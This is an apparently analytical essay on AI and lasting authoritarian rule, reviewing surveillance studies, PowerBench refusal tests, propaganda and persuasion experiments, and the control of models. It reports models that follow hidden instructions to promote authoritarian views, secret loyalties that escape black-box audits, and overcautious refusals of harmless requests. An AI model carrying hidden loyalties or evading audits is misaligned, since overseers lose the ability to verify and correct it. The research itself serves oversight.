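A world government would eliminate foreign rivals, which is why Caplan warned against creating one to deal with other dangers. In an example from MacAskill and Assadi, a world government cuts the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but locks in enough authoritarian control to make the whole future 5% less valuable. The world then keeps 95% of the future's value on average, compared with 99% without the world government. The numbers are invented, and a larger risk of extinction would reverse the result, but the example shows how a measure that makes humanity safer could make the future worse.

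### Drift and quarrels at the top

Even if a goal is perfectly preserved, its meaning can change. Suppose the founders tell an AI system to keep their party in power, and three centuries later two organisations both claim to be that party. To decide between them, the system has to learn what has happened since its creation, which may change how it understands the instruction. Finnveden and colleagues suggest reviving several copies of the original system, telling each of them the facts in a different order and letting them discuss the case. If the copies could not agree, the regime could choose a safe compromise and avoid the subject in future. A very cautious regime could ban philosophical enquiry, or stop technological change so that new cases no longer arose.

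These last measures bring back Caplan's dilemma, because a regime that stops learning falls behind its rivals. It can safely prevent drift by stagnating only if it has no rivals. The argument for faithful execution therefore depends partly on the argument about dominance.

However, drift may matter less to the regime's subjects than to its founders. China moved a long way from Mao's ideas and remained a dictatorship. Similarly, AI systems could gradually misread a dead ruler's wishes while continuing to deny everyone else a say.

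Quarrels within the ruling group are a more direct threat. Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human brain could come into conflict, because each would care about its own happiness. The Politburo of Stalin copies that MacAskill imagines might therefore be as dangerous to its members as the real one was. Artificial minds without selfish goals would avoid this problem, but someone would have to choose their goals.

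An oligarchy would first have to agree on what to lock in. Finnveden and colleagues consider such agreement a much bigger obstacle than the economic cost of stability. They suggest that AI might also solve this problem, since rivals could jointly build a system to enforce a compromise that none of them could later break. The dictators and allies Svolik studied had no court that could enforce their bargains. An AI system that could do so would remove one of the main reasons ruling groups break up. But the allies would have to trust one another until it was ready, and anyone who controlled its construction could secretly bias it in his own favour.

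A ruler who can still change his mind also makes a regime less stable. MacAskill and Assadi argue that even an immortal dictator might learn what was morally right and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. In his earlier paper, MacAskill accepts that a dictator might choose to give up power, but he thinks serious reflection is less likely when nobody can make a ruler defend his views. This is plausible, though Khrushchev and Gorbachev both changed course while leading systems that discouraged dissent.

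### Decades or millennia

The two timescales require very different things of a regime. A regime with an annual risk of collapse of about 1.4% has an even chance of lasting fifty years, and that risk is not far below the 2% that Geddes and colleagues found for monarchies. The Soviet Union lasted about seventy years with human soldiers and officials. AI that made a ruler's forces more reliable could plausibly let other dictatorships last about as long, without perfect alignment, immortal leaders or control of the world.

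To last for millennia, such a regime would need nearly everything that Finnveden and colleagues describe, and it would have to permanently defeat its foreign rivals or make a permanent peace with them. There is no known reason why this is impossible, but nobody has shown that all the conditions are likely to hold at once.

An AI-enabled oligarchy would have to last only decades to justify far more research than a few dozen people can do, because a generation with no means of removing its rulers would be a disaster by ordinary political standards. It would have to last much longer for the danger to rank with human extinction. A 10% chance of a regime that lasts 50 years is 5 expected years of misrule, whereas a 0.1% chance of one that lasts a million years is 1,000. The second figure depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can estimate. People who distrust such calculations can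 still accept the case based on decades, much as Karnofsky thinks most of his own argument survives without lock-in.

In MacAskill's account of escape velocity, a few decades of secure rule may be the first step towards permanent rule. Work that prevents a seizure of power is useful whether the regime would last for decades or permanently. Preparing for recovery, for example by keeping some countries free and independent, is more valuable if such regimes do eventually fall.

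## Field evidence: what AI has done for governments so far

Governments have used simple forms of AI to control their citizens for over a decade, and researchers have measured some of the results.

Democracy declined over the same period. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Autocracies were home to 74% of the world's people, up from 50% in 2005. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg produces these figures by combining the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, so V-Dem's classification of it as an autocracy has a large effect on the population figure. The United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, although the scores for its elections held steady.

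AI did not start this decline. V-Dem's average score for liberal democracy peaked in 2003 if countries are weighted by population, and in 2012 if every country counts equally. Few police forces had useful facial recognition in either year. The most common tactic in the 44 countries now becoming more autocratic is media censorship, which governments practised long before they had computers. AI may still have made things worse in some places, and the best evidence on that comes from China.

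### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition helps Chinese local governments suppress unrest, and whether police orders for the technology make AI firms more innovative. If both are true, autocracy and AI development could strengthen each other.

The researchers took their data on unrest from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports. It contained 9,267 relevant events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as a threat to boycott. They then searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies. In a 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system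 that would cover at least 30 million people.

Police bought more of the technology after unrest, while purchases had risen only slightly beforehand. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter.

This pattern alone doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for its police. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to help isolate the effect of unrest. A thunderstorm can affect whether people in one city join a wave of protest, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy software three months later. An automated procedure chose the most useful predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China that day. When the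 researchers counted only the unrest that these predictors explained, the estimated effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. But the procedure divides the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 divisions was 0.24, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

It is harder to find out whether the technology worked. Police buy the most AI where they expect the most trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how strongly different prefectures reacted to weather that usually brings people out. Their basic result is roughly

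effect of such weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *A*

where *A* is the amount of AI the local police had already bought, in standard deviations above the average. The effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average amount and 0.69 in one that is a standard deviation above it, a reduction of a quarter. When police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the same step up in the combined stock cut the effect by more than half. Cameras without facial recognition made no clear difference.

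AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks had no detectable effect on unrest, which counts against the explanation that places with a lot of police AI were also better governed. Past unrest did not explain the result, and allowing for police recruitment barely changed it. But nobody assigned the technology to prefectures at random, and the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in two of the four main versions of the analysis. Police who are good at surveillance might also be good at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues answer that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that the results are similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

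One of their smaller findings bears directly on the fear that AI will reduce a ruler's need for other people. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks, though the remaining officers still had to make the arrests.

The evidence on innovation is mixed. In the two years after winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten (49%) more software products than it otherwise would have. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, though the neural network that sorted products by customer had a median accuracy of 72%. Winning a police contract also raised a firm's chance of starting to export by three to four percentage points, in a group where only 1% of firms exported.

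Beraja and colleagues tested whether any government contract would have helped firms as much by comparing police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in the same places. The police contracts led to about ten more products. When they allowed for the size of the firm and the value of the contract, the difference shrank to about four and was no longer statistically significant. The difference stayed significant when they used unrest predicted from the weather. They argue that allowing for contract value removes part of the effect they want to measure, since money is one way a contract helps a firm. That is reasonable, but it also means that much of the benefit may come from large orders rather than from anything specific to political control.

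They do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. They studied only facial-recognition firms, so they could not tell whether police demand drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI.

### Sales to other governments

A ruler can use these tools without a domestic AI industry. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) gathered data on the worldwide trade in surveillance AI for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* and found that China exports substantially more than any other country. Autocracies and weak democracies are the most likely buyers, and they buy from China especially after domestic unrest, much as Chinese police departments buy from local firms after unrest in their own areas.

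An earlier version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* reported no similar tendency for autocracies to import more of China's other advanced technology, or more AI from the United States. This suggests that buyers with weak institutions want something particular to Chinese surveillance AI, such as its price, features or terms of sale, and are not simply buying more of everything from China.

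The purchases coincide with a wider decline in the buying governments' institutions. The technology may have helped cause the decline, but a government that had already decided to crack down would probably both weaken the courts and buy cameras. It is hard to distinguish between these explanations using timing alone.

Surveillance AI helps incumbents even though it is widely for sale, because only the government has the police force and the legal power to put cameras in the street.

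### Six systems, from Amsterdam to Xinjiang

Democracies buy surveillance systems too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information in countries with very different governments. It covers only systems with enough public documentation in English.

| System | Official purpose | A problem the study identified |
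|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety number-plate cameras, United States | Policing | Officers must record a reason for each search, but often enter a vague one |
| Facial-recognition vans, United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Operators have wide freedom to decide what use is proportionate |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | In tests, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
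| Lavender, Israeli army in Gaza | Identifying militants | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), Xinjiang | Policing | It singles out Uyghurs, an ethnic minority, for detention |
| Sfera, Moscow metro | Paying fares by face | Police used it to detain people who had protested |

The researchers followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, its public justification, procurement, design, connection to other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and current state. At each stage they looked for features that support any of six authoritarian practices: giving the executive more means of coercion, weakening accountability, providing safeguards that exist only on paper, controlling information, acting against people before they have done anything, and excluding a group from equal rights.

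The researchers found the features in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, though they had expected a sharp difference between the two. Several systems drew on data that citizens had given the state for another reason. Sfera began as a convenient way to pay, but the authorities connected it to passport and other administrative records. By 2022 Moscow police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. Some past protesters said police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun.

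Human checks often failed. The Israeli army says that analysts verify each Lavender target against international law and its own directives. But according to the investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite, the analysts were under pressure to meet performance standards and checked only that the target was male.

The systems did not need advanced AI to do harm. In Xinjiang, the authorities use sophisticated computer vision to collect information, but simple rules to decide whom to detain. Sania and colleagues conclude that authoritarian uses of AI are already a danger, whether or not frontier AI advances.

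The study's six cases were chosen for their type and documentation, so they can't show how common these problems are. The study also looked for features that help authoritarian practices and left features that hinder them to future work, so it was bound to find more of the first kind. It does show that a democratic constitution doesn't keep out features that help authoritarian practices, but its cases suggest that the type of regime affects what happens next. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck for bias, published the results and scrapped the system, partly because it performed worse than the existing process. In Russia, a 2022 law limited the use of biometric data but exempted security agencies.

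In the United States, Flock Safety's cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities, and many belong to businesses and homeowners' associations. When these owners share data informally with the police, federal agencies can get around state laws that restrict access. A rule that binds only one central agency would leave out much of this network. Research on surveillance law needs to address this gap.

### Censorship and the dictator's information problem

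Much less is known about how well AI works for censorship. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese platforms WeChat, Weibo and Douyin use AI to scan text, photographs and video as people post them. The software can block a post before it spreads, whereas older methods relied more on deleting it afterwards. It also lets platforms carry out government orders faster. Large language models might understand jokes and hints that simpler software misses. However, evidence of what these tools can do does not establish how much dissent they stop.

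AI censors may miss a good deal of criticism because they learn from examples of forbidden speech. When punishment becomes harsher, people stop criticising the government openly, and many say nothing or use coded language. The censor then has fewer clear examples to learn from, just when it needs to recognise disguised criticism. The political scientist Eddie Yang first called this the "digital dictator's dilemma" and now calls it the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

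Yang tested the idea with an AI experiment and data on censorship in China. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI became less accurate at censorship where there had been more censorship and repression before. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) welcomed this as a proper test of an argument that its author had helped make in a magazine essay, but only as a plausible claim.

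Yang's result is compatible with the findings on facial recognition. Frightened people can hide their opinions more easily than their faces, so repression spoils data about what people believe much more than data about where they go. A government could try to get around the problem by training its censorship models on writing from freer countries, although the models would then learn less about local slang and grievances.

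Better data would not remove a second difficulty. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), in the Journal of Democracy, points out that any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for acting. Suppose a city of ten million people contains 1,000 opposition organisers. A system with a low threshold might flag 900 of them along with 1% of everyone else, which is about 100,000 innocent people, and this angers people who had given the government no trouble. If the threshold is raised until the system flags only one innocent person in 10,000, false alarms fall to about 1,000, but the system might then find only 400 organisers and leave the rest free. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, this trade-off is why China has swung between tightening and abruptly loosening control.

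How much AI's inaccuracy limits a ruler depends on how much he cares about false alarms. In Xinjiang, the authorities used signs as arbitrary as facial expressions and still carried out mass detention. Inaccurate AI can serve a government willing to lock up a large part of a minority, though it is a poor tool for quietly arresting a few opponents.

Even in China, control depends on people as well as software. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. Protests over land, wages and pollution continue. In 2022 the movement against COVID lockdowns grew for months across the country despite online censorship and surveillance.

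AI can also help people hold governments to account. Beraja and colleagues studied a surveillance programme from outside by using machine learning to find reports of unrest and classify thousands of software products. Journalists and courts could search contracts and official records in the same way, but they often cannot get the documents, and better software does not solve that problem. Sania and colleagues found little public information about the design or testing of most of the systems they examined.

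### From fewer protests to longer rule

Protest is only one of the threats a dictator faces. In Svolik's data, uprisings and public pressure removed about 20% of leaders, and insiders removed most of the rest. If police AI made those public threats a quarter less likely to succeed, and the same shares applied to whole regimes, a 5% annual risk of collapse would fall to about 4.7%. A regime would need an annual risk of 0.07% to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years. The calculation is crude, because Beraja and colleagues measured local unrest rather than attempts to overthrow the government, and because police could also use the technology to watch disloyal officials. Even so, the measured effect is far from lock-in.

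The Chinese data cover about seven years, half the lifetime of the median autocratic regime. They cannot show whether protesters eventually learn to avoid the cameras, or whether grievances build into a larger revolt.

The systems in these studies also do a narrower job than the AI in the threat models. They recognise faces, search records and flag suspects, but human officers decide whether to act. AI that replaced those officers could have a far greater effect than facial recognition has had. Data from the 2010s are not enough to determine how much greater the effect would be, or how much the government's opponents would gain from equally capable AI.

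Autocracies can still be reversed. Nord and colleagues report that 70% of those that begin to democratise succeed, although only 18 countries were democratising in 2025. According to Re: Russia, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, thinks the present turn towards autocracy is slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent and less firmly established.

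## Experiments: persuasion, requests for power and secret loyalties

Large language models can write propaganda and advise on political campaigns, which the facial-recognition systems that police bought in the 2010s could not do. Researchers have begun to test how persuasive these models are and whether they will help people who want power.

### Which requests for power models refuse

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones on 576 requests for help with changing who holds power. It also included 192 control requests that shift nobody's power but that a cautious model might still decline. The first three examples in the table are invented.

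| Type of request | What would change | Example | Average refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | The user gains power and nobody loses any | A scientist wants to become an authority in her field | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | Someone else loses power and the user gains none | An employee wants a manager in another department stripped of authority | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing | The user takes power from someone else | A deputy wants his director's job | 23.6% |
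| Control | Nobody's power changes | A writer wants dark fiction | 20.3% |

Excluding the control, all 24 models refused power grabbing most often and self-empowerment least often. The refusal rate for power grabbing was about six percentage points higher than the other two power-shifting rates combined. Martorell and colleagues suggest that models may refuse power grabbing more because it would entrench power in the hands of people willing to take it from others. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because the three types of request describe different situations and may differ in other ways.

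The models' refusal rate rose from 13.8% for power grabs targeting an individual to 41.3% for those targeting a whole society. The control requests showed no such trend, so the models were not just more cautious about any request concerning a society. This is encouraging because the largest power grabs matter most for extreme power concentration. But the models still gave some help with nearly 59% of the power grabs targeting a whole society.

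The requests named no method and excluded explicitly illegal means, so that any refusal would be a response to the goal. It isn't obvious how many of them the models should have refused. An opposition party that asks for help winning an election also wants to take power from someone else, and a model that refused every such request would protect whoever already held office. The user's existing position made no detectable difference to refusals within any single type of request, although models were slightly more likely to refuse dominant users when the researchers pooled all three types.

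Refusal rates also varied widely between models. One model refused only 1% of the power-shifting requests, while another refused about 35%. Somebody who wants help can try several models, so the most compliant one may matter more than the average.

The study has other limits. Each model received a single message, so the results don't show what a persistent user could obtain. The models also ran with reasoning switched off, so they didn't work through the problem before answering. In a preliminary check of eight models, switching reasoning on lowered refusal on average. One automated judge graded all 495,936 responses, and it agreed with the majority of human graders on 88% of a sample of 60. It counted partial help as help and did not measure the quality of the advice. A refusal also prevents nothing if the user can get the same advice elsewhere, and a user who lacks money, followers or an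 office may be unable to act on the advice a model gives.

### Whether it matters who is asking

To test for national bias, Martorell and colleagues rewrote the requests in 18 versions, varying the nationalities of the user and the target. Models were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take power from others. The odds of refusal were 16% lower when the United States was the target. A model that refused 25% of power grabs by American users, for example, would refuse about 22% of those against American targets. When nobody stood to lose power, the models slightly favoured American users.

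The models showed no overall bias for or against China, but they were more reluctant to help Chinese users take power from China's allies or from neutral countries than to help users from those countries take power from China. The pattern was similar in American and Chinese models, which counts against the idea that models simply favour the country where their developer is based. The researchers acknowledge that the countries aligned with China are also poorer and less democratic on average, so the models may be responding to those differences.

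These biases are small compared with the differences between models. In requests that pitted the American side against the Chinese side, swapping the two sides changed the raw refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points.

Models were more likely to refuse a request from a user who claimed to be an AI agent than from a person. The odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of power-shifting request, which would raise a refusal rate of 25% to 40%. The odds rose by only about 43% for the control requests, so a general tendency to refuse AI agents doesn't fully explain the effect.

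An AI-enabled coup might need AI systems to cooperate with one another, and a model that distrusts other AI agents could slow such a plot a little. But the experiment changed only what the user claimed to be, so an agent could avoid the extra suspicion by posing as a person.

### Leanings towards democratic and authoritarian leaders

A model might decline to help with a power grab and still present dictators favourably to its users. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading models in English and Mandarin. It first used the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire with statements such as "An insult to our honor should always be punished." The models rated their agreement from 1 to 6, and most averaged below the midpoint of 3.5, which indicates that they tended to reject authoritarian attitudes. All eight scored higher in Mandarin, though the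 difference was statistically significant for only four. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest score, 3.86 in Mandarin.

The researchers then asked the models 39 questions about the leaders of 197 countries and converted the answers into a score from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). In English, every model preferred democratic leaders, by an average of about 0.17. In Mandarin, the average gap was about 0.11. All eight models rated authoritarian leaders more favourably in Mandarin than in English, but most also rated democratic leaders more favourably, so part of the shift may come from models generally answering more warmly in Mandarin.

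In a third test, the researchers asked the models for role models of 222 nationalities without mentioning politics. Authoritarian figures, such as Fidel Castro, made up about 14% of the people named in English and 19% in Mandarin. Some models may have taken "role model" to mean a famous person, and a country with a long history of dictatorship has fewer famous democrats. When the researchers defined the term as someone who benefits society, the models named fewer authoritarians but still named some.

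*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that language had a similar effect on models' answers about US-China tensions. All 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English. Switching to Portuguese shifted answers only about a seventh as much, so the effect was mostly specific to Mandarin. A likely cause is the Chinese text that models learn from, some of which repeats the government's positions.

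It is less clear that these leanings affect what models do for their users. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, criticise the F-scale as outdated and argue that opinions about leaders reveal associations with political figures, not authoritarian behaviour. They gave 17 models 15 questionnaires, including the F-scale, and 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political subjects. All the models agreed with a substantial share of the authoritarian statements in the questionnaires, but in the writing tasks, finished models endorsed authoritarian views in only about 1% to 8% of responses.

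The multiple-choice questionnaires also did not predict which models would endorse authoritarian views in the realistic tasks. The correlation was close to zero, though this is a rough estimate because it is based on only 14 models. The results of *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, which relied mostly on multiple-choice answers, are therefore better evidence about what models absorb from their training data than about how they influence the public.

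### Helping with state propaganda

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour more directly by asking 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from real information operations, which are coordinated efforts by one state to influence public opinion in another. The researchers' software collects about a million items a week from media outlets and official accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. It picks out claims that would be harmful if believed, and the scores exclude any that a fact-checking model has labelled true. Each week the researchers put 50 of the remaining claims to every model in four different wordings.

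A model's integrity score is the share of its responses that neither repeated the claim at full strength nor made it worse. In July 2026, scores ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral, to 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In over 60% of their responses, the three Mistral models invented details that made the claim more harmful. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the claim in 44.5% of responses and weakened it in another 35.4%, but never made it worse.

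Newer models were not always stricter. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13.2% of the requests, compared with about 3% for its predecessor.

A model may score highly by avoiding politics altogether rather than by recognising propaganda, so Quelle and colleagues also asked for posts about harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 95% of these requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 with only 70%. Haiku often failed because it added unwanted advice about journalism, so its score on the propaganda test partly reflects general caution.

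A second control used well-founded criticisms of China, such as statements about the mass detention of Uyghurs. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, complied with only 18% of these requests, compared with 96% of the requests about harmless facts. For Kimi K3, another Chinese model, part of the restriction came from a separate filter used by its developer, Moonshot, which blocked 55 of the 200 requests. GLM 5.2, also Chinese, complied with both kinds of request at nearly the same rate, so not every Chinese model avoids criticizing China.

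The test used only English and measured the models' willingness to write posts, not whether anyone believed them. A government planning a propaganda campaign needs only one willing model, and most of the 17 complied with more than half of the requests. The results for DeepSeek and Kimi are more relevant to the risk of a lasting oligarchy, because they suggest that a developer, or a government that can pressure the developer, can decide which true statements a widely used model will help people publish.

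### AI against skilled human persuaders

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI systems changed voters' minds, mainly by presenting relevant facts and evidence. It also reports conflicting findings on whether AI persuades better when it tailors a message to the listener.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled persuaders who had strong reasons to try. The study included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. It was funded by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body where several of the researchers work.

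In the first three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people's ratings than the control conversation did.

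| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the subjects | 6.9 |
| The top tenth of contestants in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | Eight hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a tool based on the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
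| AI systems | None | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the subjects, and the best performers won up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

The AI seems to have won by giving people more information, faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well, and better than the number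 of accurate claims did.

Participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were wrong. If the audience cannot detect inaccurate claims, accuracy depends mainly on whoever trains and instructs the AI.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

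Most of these effects did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and about five months after the later ones. Among those who answered the policy questions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

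### From a conversation to political control

Suppose a campaign got one voter in ten to have a conversation like those in the experiments. If the effects were the same outside a paid study, average agreement across the electorate would be about 1.3 points higher at first and 0.2 points higher ten months later. A well-timed campaign might decide a close referendum, though a point on an opinion scale is not the same as a percentage point of the vote. Getting a tenth of the electorate to spend 14 minutes in the conversation would be the harder task. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

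The participants in these experiments were also paid volunteers who talked to strangers. A friend or a local politician whom people already trust might do better than either the debaters or the AI. The experiments also did not test what happens when people hear from AI on both sides, as they could if rival campaigns used it too.

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so a company or government that controlled a popular one would already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such a supplier could gain influence by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to them. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the persuasive effect.

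The persuasion experiments support the fear of AI-assisted campaigning much better than the fear of an AI-assisted coup, because changing a volunteer's opinion about British policy is very different from convincing an officer that the rest of the army has changed sides. An effect that fades within months would still last long enough for a coup, since in Singh's account officers have to believe only for a few hours that the plotters will win.

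### Who controls the model

A company that builds a product on a language model gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. PowerBench used a neutral system prompt that told the model only that it was a helpful assistant and, in the nationality tests, what country the user was from. Other researchers have tested system prompts with political instructions.

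Einwiller and colleagues told 17 models to secretly promote authoritarian views. Fifteen promoted them more than before, and the increase was very large in the realistic writing tasks. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Russian model YandexGPT 5 resisted. The researchers describe the instruction as simple and say writing one requires no expertise.

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared instructions that favoured government authority with instructions that favoured individual rights. In English, the choice of instructions changed models' average support for restricting rights by 3.10 points, on a measure where about 4 indicates a very large effect. Models varied widely in how susceptible they were to the instructions, and a model's support for restrictions before it received political instructions did not predict its susceptibility.

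Besides writing instructions, developers can retrain a model, remove its safeguards or put a filter in front of it, as Moonshot did. A government could order a developer to do the same, or train a model of its own. Several developers have published policies against helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately, but the tests of public models do not show whether a developer would apply its policy to its own leaders.

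A secret loyalty, which Davidson and colleagues consider a possible route to a coup, would be even harder to find with these tests. A model could refuse every request in PowerBench and still be secretly loyal to someone. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that narrow secret loyalties can escape some current audits. Passing those audits is therefore weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty, though the result does not show that any model in public use has one.

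An ordinary user who wants to take power from a whole society will therefore meet some resistance from many public models, but can usually find one that helps. A head of state or the chief executive of a frontier developer could use a version of a model that no outsider has tested. Outsiders could run PowerBench on it only if the people who control it allowed them to or the law required it.

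## Technical and governance controls: the argument and the cases of 2026

A developer can train a model to refuse a stranger who wants help taking over a country, but the developer's chief executive can order a version that complies. Anyone who can retrain a model, replace it, or change the instructions and filters around it can undo a technical control, so the control binds them only if they agree to leave it in place. This is called the consent problem, and it doesn't arise for people who can only use the model. The leaders of frontier developers can make all of these changes, and heads of government can often order them. Davidson and colleagues consider these same people best placed to stage an AI-enabled coup.

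Governance controls can avoid this problem by giving rights to outsiders. A statute can let a regulator inspect a model, a contract can let a supplier refuse a particular use, and a court can punish a company that lies. The leader does not have to agree, but somebody with authority over the leader must create these rights, and somebody must be willing to enforce them.

The same test applies to technical and governance controls. A control restrains a person only if that person cannot remove it alone and someone who does not take that person's orders can check whether it still works.

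### Who installs, verifies and removes each control

| Control | Who installs it | Who can verify it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse | The developer | Anyone who can test the version in use | The developer, or anyone who has the weights and can retrain them |
| Audit for secret loyalties | The developer, or a law or buyer that demands one | Auditors who can see the weights and training records | Whoever grants the auditors access |
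| Registry of weight hashes | An independent body with the developer's cooperation | Anyone who can check the model that is running | Whoever runs the registry or controls the computers |
| Approval by several parties | Whoever runs the system | The approvers, and auditors who inspect the software | Whoever can replace the approvers or rewrite the software |
| Purchase from several suppliers | The buyer | Legislators, auditors and rival suppliers | The buyer |
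| Mandatory disclosure | A legislature | Regulators, courts and employees who report violations | The legislature, or officials who stop enforcing the law |

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. If anyone changes a single number in a model's weights, the hash changes. Longview Philanthropy suggests checking the hash of a model's weights against an independent registry, which would let an army confirm that it is running the model that auditors examined. The check does not show that the auditors did their job well, and it misses changes outside the weights, such as a new system prompt. Longview Philanthropy also warns that a state could misuse such mechanisms to control how companies train their models.

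How well a requirement for several approvals prevents abuse depends on how independent the approvers are. Suppose that a dangerous change to a model needs three signatures, and that each signatory has a 20% chance of going along with an improper order. If they decide independently, the chance that all three sign is 0.8%. If the person giving the order also appoints the signatories and picks people who think alike, the chance could be close to 20%.

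People who only use a public model cannot remove any of these controls. They can rephrase a request or try another company's model, but they cannot change the model itself unless the developer has released the weights. With the weights, they can retrain their own copy to stop refusing.

An employee of a frontier developer may be able to reach the weights and the training data, and could use that access to steal a model or train a hidden loyalty into it. Technical controls work well against this threat because the employee's superiors want them. A chief executive has strong reasons to prevent both, and can pay for security, access logs and a second person's review of important changes.

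The head of the company can dismiss the signatories, choose friendly auditors or order a new model that nobody outside has tested. A disclosure law is harder to escape, because an executive who lied to the regulator would depend on every employee who knew the truth to stay silent. Governance controls therefore have their clearest advantage against company leaders, provided the state is willing to enforce them.

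A head of government may command the regulators who enforce the law, and can classify the records those regulators need. In a democracy, he usually cannot repeal a statute or dismiss judges on his own, so a control can survive if courts and legislators have their own access to the evidence. In a dictatorship, the ruler may control every body in the table. Longview Philanthropy plans to focus on democracies because influencing how authoritarian governments use AI seems much harder.

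### The case for technical controls

Developers do not need to wait for legislation to start on alignment audits and internal security, which 80,000 Hours considers quite tractable. A developer that adopts these measures early may also find them hard to abandon once its staff and customers expect them.

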